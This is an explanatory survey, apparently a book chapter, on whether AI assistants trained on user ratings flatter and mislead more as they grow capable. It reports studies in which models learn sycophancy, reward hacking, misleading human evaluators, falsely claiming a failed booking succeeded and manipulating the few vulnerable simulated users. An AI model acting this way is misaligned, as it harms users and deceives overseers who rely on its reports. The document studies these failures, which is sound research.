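If users can't see a product's drawback themselves, a competitor might point it out. In 1995 Shapiro argued that makers of equipment with expensive spare parts and supplies had a direct incentive to charge a fair overall price and tell buyers about it. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed why competitors may not reveal such drawbacks, even when advertising is free and competition is intense.

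Gabaix and Laibson illustrate what they call the "curse of debiasing" with a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but end up spending $20 on them, and the extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition drives the room price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and tells guests about Hilton's charges in its advertising. Guests who see the advertisement stay at Hilton and avoid the extras by bringing a cell phone or taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to $10. Their total cost is $90, compared with $100 at Transparent. The advertisement therefore helps Hilton's customers save money but wins Transparent none of them.

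Hilton can charge $20 for extras and sell them only to naive guests, or charge $10, which is just low enough that informed guests don't bother to avoid them, and sell to everyone. Hiding the higher price is more profitable if more than half of the guests are naive. If avoiding the extras took informed guests only $2 worth of effort, hiding would be more profitable with just over a tenth of guests naive. Real markets have plenty of naive buyers. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

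In the parallel case for assistants, a company's flattery keeps some users subscribed or chatting longer, and the company spends the extra income on a better model or a lower price. A user who learns about the flattery can ignore it and keep the better model or lower price, so a candid rival that paid to teach her about it would gain nothing.

This argument holds only if flattery funds something the project manager values and she can easily protect herself from it. If the flattering assistant is no better or cheaper than the candid one, she has no reason to stay once she knows it flatters her. Omissions are also much harder to correct for than compliments. She could have ignored the praise for her instincts, but knowing that assistants tend to flatter would not have told her which facts this one had left out. A user in her position gets no bargain by staying, so a candid rival has a better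 chance of attracting her.

Gabaix and Laibson also let naive customers learn, and they cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account. They expect firms to hide any particular fee less as buyers catch on. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new things to hide. Gabaix and Laibson consider the last of these the most important. Assistants change faster than bank accounts do, so a user who has learned to recognize one version's flattery may have to start again when the company replaces it a few months later.

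## The argument that the training target matters more than capability

People who hold the third position trace the gap to training, before a company releases an assistant and customers can punish it. They think an assistant flatters the project manager because its developer rewarded answers that people liked on first reading, when those people couldn't know how the advice would turn out. A developer can change what it rewards, who does the judging and when they do it, so a more capable assistant need not have a larger gap.

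The model of divided effort can express this with one more quantity. In its original form, training rewards a point of empty satisfaction as much as a point of real satisfaction. Let w be the credit that the training signal gives to empty satisfaction, from 1 for a plain star rating down to 0 for a signal that persuasion can't inflate. The assistant then maximizes a√(1 − x) + wb√x, where a and b are still its yields from helping and persuading, and the same steps as before give

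empty share of the report = w(b/a)² / (1 + w(b/a)²)

| Assistant | a | b | w | Real | Gap | Empty share of whole report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 20% |
| More capable, same ratings | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 50% |
| More capable, better signal | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.20 | 9% |

The two more capable assistants have identical abilities and differ only in the signal. But under the formula, if persuasion doubles relative to help, w has to fall to a quarter of its old value to keep the empty share constant. If persuasion grows this way and the signal doesn't improve, the share rises.

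### Rating the advice after the outcome

A delayed rating is the most obvious way to lower w. It is also slow, and a developer can't decently let people follow bad advice in order to collect their regrets. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, got around both problems by simulating the consequences. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see the specifications.
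2. The customer buys one of the products or buys nothing.
3. A *world model*, a language model that predicts what happens next, tells the customer how the purchase turned out.
4. The customer compares two such encounters and picks the better one, now knowing the outcomes.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these choices in the usual way.

Ordinary training skips the third step, so the customer's rating is partly a forecast, and the assistant can raise it by making the customer more optimistic. When the customer rates with hindsight, the rating reflects an outcome that depends on what they bought and not on how the assistant described it, so overselling doesn't help. The world model can be fairly crude, since its mistakes don't depend on the assistant's words.

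Liang and colleagues scored real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise as the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. Their simulated ratings used the same scale, from −1 to 1, so the gap is the rating minus the benefit. One small model trained on immediate ratings had an average rating of 0.97 and a benefit of −0.71, a gap of 1.68. The same model trained with hindsight had a rating of 0.41 and a benefit of 0.18, a gap of 0.23. When the team used the small assistant itself as the world model, the benefit was still positive, at 0.12.

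They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants, which they had built from a single starting model.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' returns | 64% | 23% |

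Shoppers who used the first assistant would have done better on average by buying nothing, yet they rated it slightly higher when they left. A company that ran an A/B test on those initial ratings would have found no reason to prefer the better assistant.

The participants and their ratings were real, but in training a single language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the outcomes. The shopping was also artificial. The team assigned each person a requirement, generated the two assistants' replies in advance and revealed the outcome within minutes. The outcome was a simple fact, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. A world model could judge the freelance plan without waiting ten weeks, but it would have to predict how a freelancer with no clients fares. Liang and colleagues accept that long, branching situations will need more elaborate simulations. Their experiment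 also compares two targets at one level of capability, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts as assistants improve.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a later method that gets hindsight from a real user's next message, which often shows that an answer went wrong. The model reconsiders its answer after seeing that message, and training makes the parts it would now drop less likely. This catches an ignored instruction or a broken script, but not advice that fails three months after the chat.

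### Giving the judge a second voice

Developers can also change what the judge hears before deciding. In 2018 Irving, Amodei and Christiano proposed training AI through *debate*, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Christiano expects capability to widen the gap, but if debate works, persuasive skill can help the judge find the right answer.

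*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this argument. Human judges chose between two answers to questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read but their AI advisers could. The judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and 88% with two advisers arguing against each other.

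The team then made the advisers more persuasive, largely through best-of-n sampling for arguments likely to persuade a judge. AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with lone advisers. A debater who makes a false claim gives the opponent something to attack, so greater skill on both sides helped the correct side more, whereas a lone adviser has no opponent. Khan and colleagues suspected that their models already argued well for correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. They also gave the advisers a tool that verified quotations from the story, and warned that without it a dishonest debater could invent its own version of events.

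Later results are more mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose obscure scientific topics on which about half of their judges started with a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser produced no gain. Judges had only two options, so 57.6% is not far above chance. On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported a 6.9% gain in human accuracy from debate and a 1.3% loss from a single adviser.

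With AI judges, debate sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found gains on programming and logic problems in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarize the objection and treat it as testimony. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, and further rounds added little, so the method would need little compute.

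These experiments tested judging, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate as the training signal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging AI judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's scores rose while its share of correct answers fell. When the model also played a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was modestly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), and training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic had a word limit because in early runs without one it won almost every time by writing at length, so a critic can also learn to exploit the judge.

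In an ordinary chat, the project manager hears only from the assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reported that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident beforehand, and that false claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already sure of the truth. People usually consult an assistant because they aren't sure. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, so the advantage of arguing for the truth might shrink as AI becomes more persuasive.

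A second assistant may praise the same plan instead of challenging it if its developer trained it on the same kind of ratings. The critics in these experiments had a reason to look for flaws, and the questions had known answers, whereas a judge couldn't look up whether someone should leave a job.

### How sixty models respond to pressure

If training choices matter most, assistants from different developers should behave differently even when they are about equally capable. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) compared 60 models from 13 vendors. Each model received the same four messages from a user who keeps pushing regardless of the replies. In one scene the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another they want a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take, and in a third they want encouragement to quit work and day-trade. A model *folds* if it gives up the position Parikh decided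 in advance it should keep. He wrote three scenes first and six more as a replication. Six AI coders labeled the conversations, and their labels closely matched his on a sample of 198.

More capable models folded less. The rank correlation between a model's fold rate and its score on a public capability index, where −1 would mean a perfectly inverse ranking, was −0.64 on the first scenes and −0.69 on the replication. With more than fifty models, that is very unlikely to be chance, and the pattern also held within vendors. This differs from earlier reports that sycophancy grows with scale. But capability and release date had a correlation of 0.92, and when either was held fixed, the other's correlation with folding was weak and not significant. Newer models may fold less because they know more or because developers changed how they train them after seeing sycophancy cause trouble, and these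 data are not enough to tell which.

The vendor results are less clear-cut. On the first scenes, vendor explained 27% of the variation in fold rates, which was not significant (p = 0.077) because randomly shuffled vendor labels explain about 16% on average. On the replication scenes it explained 44%, which was significant. Anthropic's models folded in 7% of conversations, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%.

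Much of that separation came from a single scene, in which a user who is leaving nursing school in her last semester to run an Etsy shop asks the model to be happy for her. Models gave in 83% of the time in this scene. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave in on both attempts, and seven of them did so in no other scene. Most warned her clearly and then apologized for the warning, which Parikh concedes many readers will find reasonable. Without this scene, the vendor effect shrinks to 30% (p = 0.023), and he treats it as secondary.

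Vendors differed more reliably in how their models held firm or gave in. Of 17 ways of doing so, six varied by vendor on the first set of scenes, and four of those six varied again in the replication. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn and suggest an alternative, while OpenAI's warned less. Developers evidently shape how an assistant handles a difficult user, but these results don't show which reward produced which behavior.

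The study also has no user ratings or outcomes. Its users are scripts, the models ran without the instructions that companies add in their own apps, and each model was tested on each scene only twice. In folding, the user sways the model, but the capability argument is mostly about a model swaying the user. An assistant could resist every push in these scenes and still leave out the ten weeks of savings.

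### What developers say they reward

Developers' own accounts of their targets have moved toward the third position. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published about three months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It added that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo writes that the company still debates how to favor long-term value over short-term satisfaction, which she describes as a central question.

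Some training targets are published. OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) to guide the researchers and labelers who produce human feedback data, so that raters would judge answers by a standard as well as by taste. Anthropic researchers have described limits to this approach. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote that human feedback still plays a central role in training, alongside data that developers generate from written principles. They tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred replies that risked distorting a user's beliefs or making value-laden decisions for them.

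Outsiders can check an assistant's behavior, as Parikh did, and compare its replies with its developer's published rules. They can't tell from the replies how much weight a thumbs-up carried in training, or which candidate versions lost an A/B test. In its 2025 post, OpenAI doesn't say how it measures long-term usefulness or what it has found. A company can pursue long-term usefulness while also seeking "better use of user signals," which Altman called for, according to The Wall Street Journal.

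### Why a delayed rating can still be empty

Defenders of the capability argument can reply that a delayed rating is still a self-report, so delay alone doesn't protect it from the assistant's influence. In the shopping study, the conversation ended before the outcome arrived, and the assistant couldn't change the television's resolution. But an assistant that the project manager uses every day can keep influencing her judgment until she gives her delayed rating, just as it could keep her subscribed after her savings ran out.

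Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to influence the feedback it receives later. In one of their simulations, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time, then acts and continues rating the conversation. Simulated users who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterward, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks to get more of them to try it. The team calls this setup unrealistic, and its users were language models. But the reward came after the action, as it does with a delayed rating, and the model still learned to steer users toward whatever would please them by the time they rated.

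In another of their simulations, a booking tool failed and the model learned either to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip. A delayed rating would penalize the false claim once the user reached the airport, but it might never penalize the discouragement, because someone who stays home doesn't find out that the booking failed. Liang and colleagues' study has the same limitation, since participants who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating. An assistant trained on delayed ratings of its advice about life decisions could do well by advising caution, as people rarely discover what they missed.

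A good average rating would not rule out harm. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Using another AI to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

Supporters of better targets can answer that developers need not rely on what users say. A bank balance, a returned television or a verdict from someone who never spoke to the assistant is much harder for a persuasive assistant to influence. But Christiano's original point then applies to the new target. A bank balance would show the same loss for the project manager as for someone who knowingly spent her savings on a year she never regretted.

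## What experiments on over-optimized rewards show about capability

The dispute over training targets is partly about how far a developer can push an imperfect score before users stop gaining, and whether a more capable model reaches that point sooner. Nobody can test this directly on the project manager, because nobody can reliably measure how her life is going. Researchers have instead built settings where they know the true standard, trained a model on a flawed substitute, and recorded both scores during training.

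### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model take people's place. This gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size), and its scores counted as the truth by definition. The procedure had four steps:

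1. A policy, which was a GPT-3 model that had learned from human-written answers, writes pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one always counts as preferred.
3. The team trains a smaller proxy reward model on 90,000 of these choices.
4. The team optimizes the policy's answers against the proxy and records the gold score along the way.

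The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's average was zero and the standard deviation was one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means answers one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average.

They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, or more exactly by its square root, d, which behaves more like a distance. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

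KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Taking a single answer gives a KL of zero, and the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. For reinforcement learning, the team had to measure KL during training, and it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Two short formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

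The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

At the peak, the slope is zero. For best-of-n that means

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / (2β)

The gold reward there is α² / (4β), and it is back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance. For reinforcement learning,

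α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

The gold reward at this peak is β times d, and it reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these figures:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
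| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Picking the best of 16 answers gets 90% of the maximum benefit, and a developer who goes from 147 answers to 1,000 loses very little. However, she could not detect the loss from the proxy score. Proxy scores were harder to fit with a formula, but at large distances they kept rising roughly in a straight line while the gold reward fell. If the proxy score represents reported satisfaction, then reported satisfaction rises in this case while users become worse off.

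Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Its fit is therefore not limited to the data they used to choose it.

They trace the coefficients α and β to different causes. In their model, the proxy score is true benefit plus noise, and the mild effect of that noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after answers have become far too long.

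### Better judges and larger assistants

In the argument about assistants, proxy size stands for the judge's quality, policy size for the assistant's capability, and d for how hard the developer trains.

With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked higher when the proxy judge was larger, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough to predict the peak from the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, but β fell. Because β sits in an exponent, even a modest fall has a large effect. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

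Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a fresh proxy on them. Suppose they split the same total distance into k equal rounds. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Setting the slope to zero again puts the peak at k times the old distance, with k times the old gold reward. Gao and colleagues expect this to break down beyond some number of rounds, but they did not test it. The formula is still useful for interpreting Christiano's concession that repairs work for a while. It implies that repairs can work for a long time if each new round of labels comes from a judge who hasn't been fooled. In the experiment, the labels came from the gold model, which was never fooled.

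A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, made training settle earlier, but the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. Stopping early would have done as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a more capable policy did not widen the absolute gap between proxy and gold scores. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, expecting the larger one to find the proxy's flaws faster, as the capability argument implies. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its scores was almost the same. They got similar results with a much larger proxy.

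If the gap between reported and real gain is the same size for both policies but the larger policy's real gain is smaller, a larger share of its reported gain isn't real. The reason is fairly benign, since a model that already writes good answers has less to learn from the judge. But a company that compared two releases by how much training had raised their scores would overrate the larger one.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, one five times as large as the other, which is thin evidence for a trend, and they listed the effect of policy size for further study. Two other limits they named are more serious. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warned that the formulas may fail for models that can. And because the gold model supplied the labels, the experiment leaves out any difference between the label a person gives and what that person wants.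 As an example of this difference, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

The dispute about assistants concerns just these two cases. Christiano's argument depends on the assistant being able to influence its judge, and the project manager gave five stars to advice that did not serve her. The gold model can't be misled in either way, because it never interacts with the policy and is correct by definition. The result on policy size is therefore good evidence that capability does not make every flaw in a score worse, but weak evidence about persuasion.

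### Agents that exploit a flawed score better as they grow

Results over a wider range of capability are less reassuring. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true reward it was meant to capture. Their main measure of capability was the number of parameters in the agent's network, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

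In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, and the agent's behavior changed qualitatively. In the traffic simulation, for example, the agent controls a car merging onto a highway. The true goal is short commutes, but the flawed reward is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the cars behind. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the far more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the people on the ramp stuck.

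Increasing capability in ways other than model size also lowered the true reward. When agents trained for longer in *Riverraid*, the flawed and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. Finer control of acceleration in traffic left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one. Better information about infections lowered the true reward slightly in the COVID-19 simulation.

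The type of flaw in the reward seems to have mattered. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the flawed reward included the right goals with the wrong weights, and in three of the four where it replaced the goal with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. The remaining reward tracked traffic on only part of the road network, and it failed as well. Using a star rating to measure how someone's life is going looks more like a substitution than a wrong weight, though nine hand-written examples are too few to support a rule.

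In most of the cases, the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, but agents still exploited the difference between them. So even if a company finds that users who give its current assistant high ratings tend to fare better, this might not hold for a more capable assistant trained on those ratings.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the failures by comparing each new agent with a small, trusted one. Every detector did little better than guessing in at least one setting. Because the drops were sudden, good results from smaller agents would not have predicted them.

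Some of the failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the flawed reward measured only the patient's health risk. Larger agents lowered that risk more but used more insulin. The true reward was the patient's expected cost, including hospital visits, so a wealthy patient might consider the larger agent an improvement.

Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size. Pan and colleagues varied size far more. Their agents also started from random networks and learned everything from the flawed reward, so a bigger network was mainly better at earning that reward. A bigger language model has also been trained on more text, and it starts reward training with more information about what a good answer looks like.

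### Language models of different sizes

Later experiments on language models varied size more than Gao and colleagues did, and several found that larger models over-optimize less. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct methods, which skip the reward model. These methods use people's choices to adjust the policy, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than they were in the starting model. The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct methods and seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat ones written by people.

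Win rates also rose and then fell without a reward model as the models moved further from their starting versions. Many runs with a loose penalty performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fit them about as well.

The smallest model began to over-optimize almost at once, while the largest did so least, and hardly at all under one of the three methods. Smaller models also relied more on easy cues such as the length of the summary. This appears to contradict the capability argument. But in a direct method, a single network both learns what people prefer and writes the answers, so a larger network is a better judge as well as a more capable writer. Gao and colleagues had already found that better judges help, and the experiment can't separate that benefit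 from the effect of more capable writing.

Coding agents show a similar trend. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores on visible tests, which they could optimize against, with their scores on hidden tests. Weak and strong models alike scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge exam, did better on the hidden tests, so their gap was smaller, though even the strongest still had one. In the model of divided effort, the gap shrinks when the yield from helping grows faster than the yield from faking it. But test suites can't be persuaded, so the result is weak evidence about persuasion.

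However, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models exploited a flawed score in its test environment only above a certain size.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most direct test of policy size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, and the result depended on the judge. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, a task with no correct answer to check. The judges were language models that compared two stories and named the better one. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold judge was a separate 32-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on Reddit users' votes for stories.

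With a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and kept improving for most of the run. When a judge of the same size reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion policy still reached the highest peak, but it peaked around step 130 of roughly 460 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the two smallest near the end. We would expect this pattern if more capable policies find a judge's weak points sooner, which Raychev and colleagues consider possible but don't claim to have shown. They measured training in steps rather than KL divergence, so the larger model may have peaked sooner because it moved further with each step.

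Accuracy was a poor guide to which kind of judge to use. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on pairs of human-written stories, but the policies trained under them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even within the training of a single judge, a version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time produced better policies than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Developers who plan to improve the training target therefore need more than a judge that scores well on existing answers, because the assistant will soon write answers of a different kind.

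Raychev and colleagues also give reasons to distrust their gold judge, which is a learned model and so only a proxy for readers. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the policy's best-rated stories opened with the same line. When a second, much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the story from verdict-only training in 42 pairs, which is close to chance.

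### How far more comparisons let training go

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects over-optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model training as a developer picking the best from a large pool of answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The KL budget and the amount of comparison data both limit the choice. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the developer can't use them to find anything better than the best of those.

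The best of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Putting the two limits together gives

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed procedure can get within a constant factor of this ceiling. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one buys no further gain and risks over-optimization. If p is 1%, for illustration, the formula gives these limits:

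| Comparisons | Useful KL budget | Ceiling on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 to the useful budget, and a hundredfold increase raises the ceiling by a little over a third.

To test the rule, the team used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) of answers to questions people had asked chatbots. For each of 128 new questions, they picked the best of n answers, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern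 held, with a looser fit, when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

The experiment used a single 4-billion-parameter policy, so it cannot show whether the safe amount of optimization is smaller for larger assistants. Its noise was also random, and random errors average out over more comparisons. But if annotators tend to prefer the reply that praises the freelance plan, more comparisons will teach the proxy that preference more exactly. The rule gives a safe amount of optimization when annotators' errors are random, which may be far too much when they are consistently wrong.

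### Judgments by real people

A gold model can't show what happens when the judge is a person who can be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with checkable answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program, which was correct if it passed every test in a large set. The team did not instruct or reward the models to mislead anyone.

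The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three reward signals. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments on the same task, and another from the choices of ordinary users of a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, a model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The results of those two tests matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

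Evaluators then judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, the team hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes per answer. For programming, it hired 10 students who knew Python, gave them ten minutes per answer, and let them run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. Across 250 questions per task, training raised approval but barely changed how often the models were right.

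| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

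Approval here is a form of reported satisfaction, and correctness is a reasonable measure of real satisfaction for someone who wanted a right answer. Correctness hardly changed, so almost none of the rise in approval reflected greater real satisfaction. For those who are optimistic about users and markets, the evaluators' growing errors are a bigger concern. Evaluators rejected about 70% of the wrong programs before training and about 52% afterward. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers they caught fell by more than 40% under either signal. These experiments measured one-off checks, not the monthly detection rate in the repeat-custom model, but they suggest that training on approval can lower that rate without anyone intending it.

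Chance or carelessness is unlikely to explain these results. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the models' training than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when other researchers deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

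When Wen and colleagues trained the same kind of model with the same method but rewarded true correctness instead of human approval, the models did become more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. This supports the view that the training target matters most, though career advice has no set of verified correct answers to train on.

The evaluators in this experiment read finished answers and never talked to the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models that did talk to the users who rated them, but those users were simulated. No experiment described here trains a model on feedback from real users who had a live conversation with it.

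Wen and colleagues also used only one size of model for each task, so we can't tell from their results whether a larger model would have misled people more. It might have argued more skillfully for wrong answers, but it might also have learned to answer more of the questions correctly, which would have raised approval without misleading anyone.

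## How persuasive AI systems are and what makes them more so

Christiano's argument depends on an assistant being able to change what people say within a single conversation. Current systems do this better than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The team, which included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, registered its plans in advance.

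In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated the statement again. The persuaders were either people or AI models such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which the team had instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political subject. *Persuasive impact* is the shift in people's stated attitude or behavior compared with such a control group, in percentage points.

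The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to champion debaters, and included professional canvassers, who ask the public for support or donations for a cause.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive impact (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey-takers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
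| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

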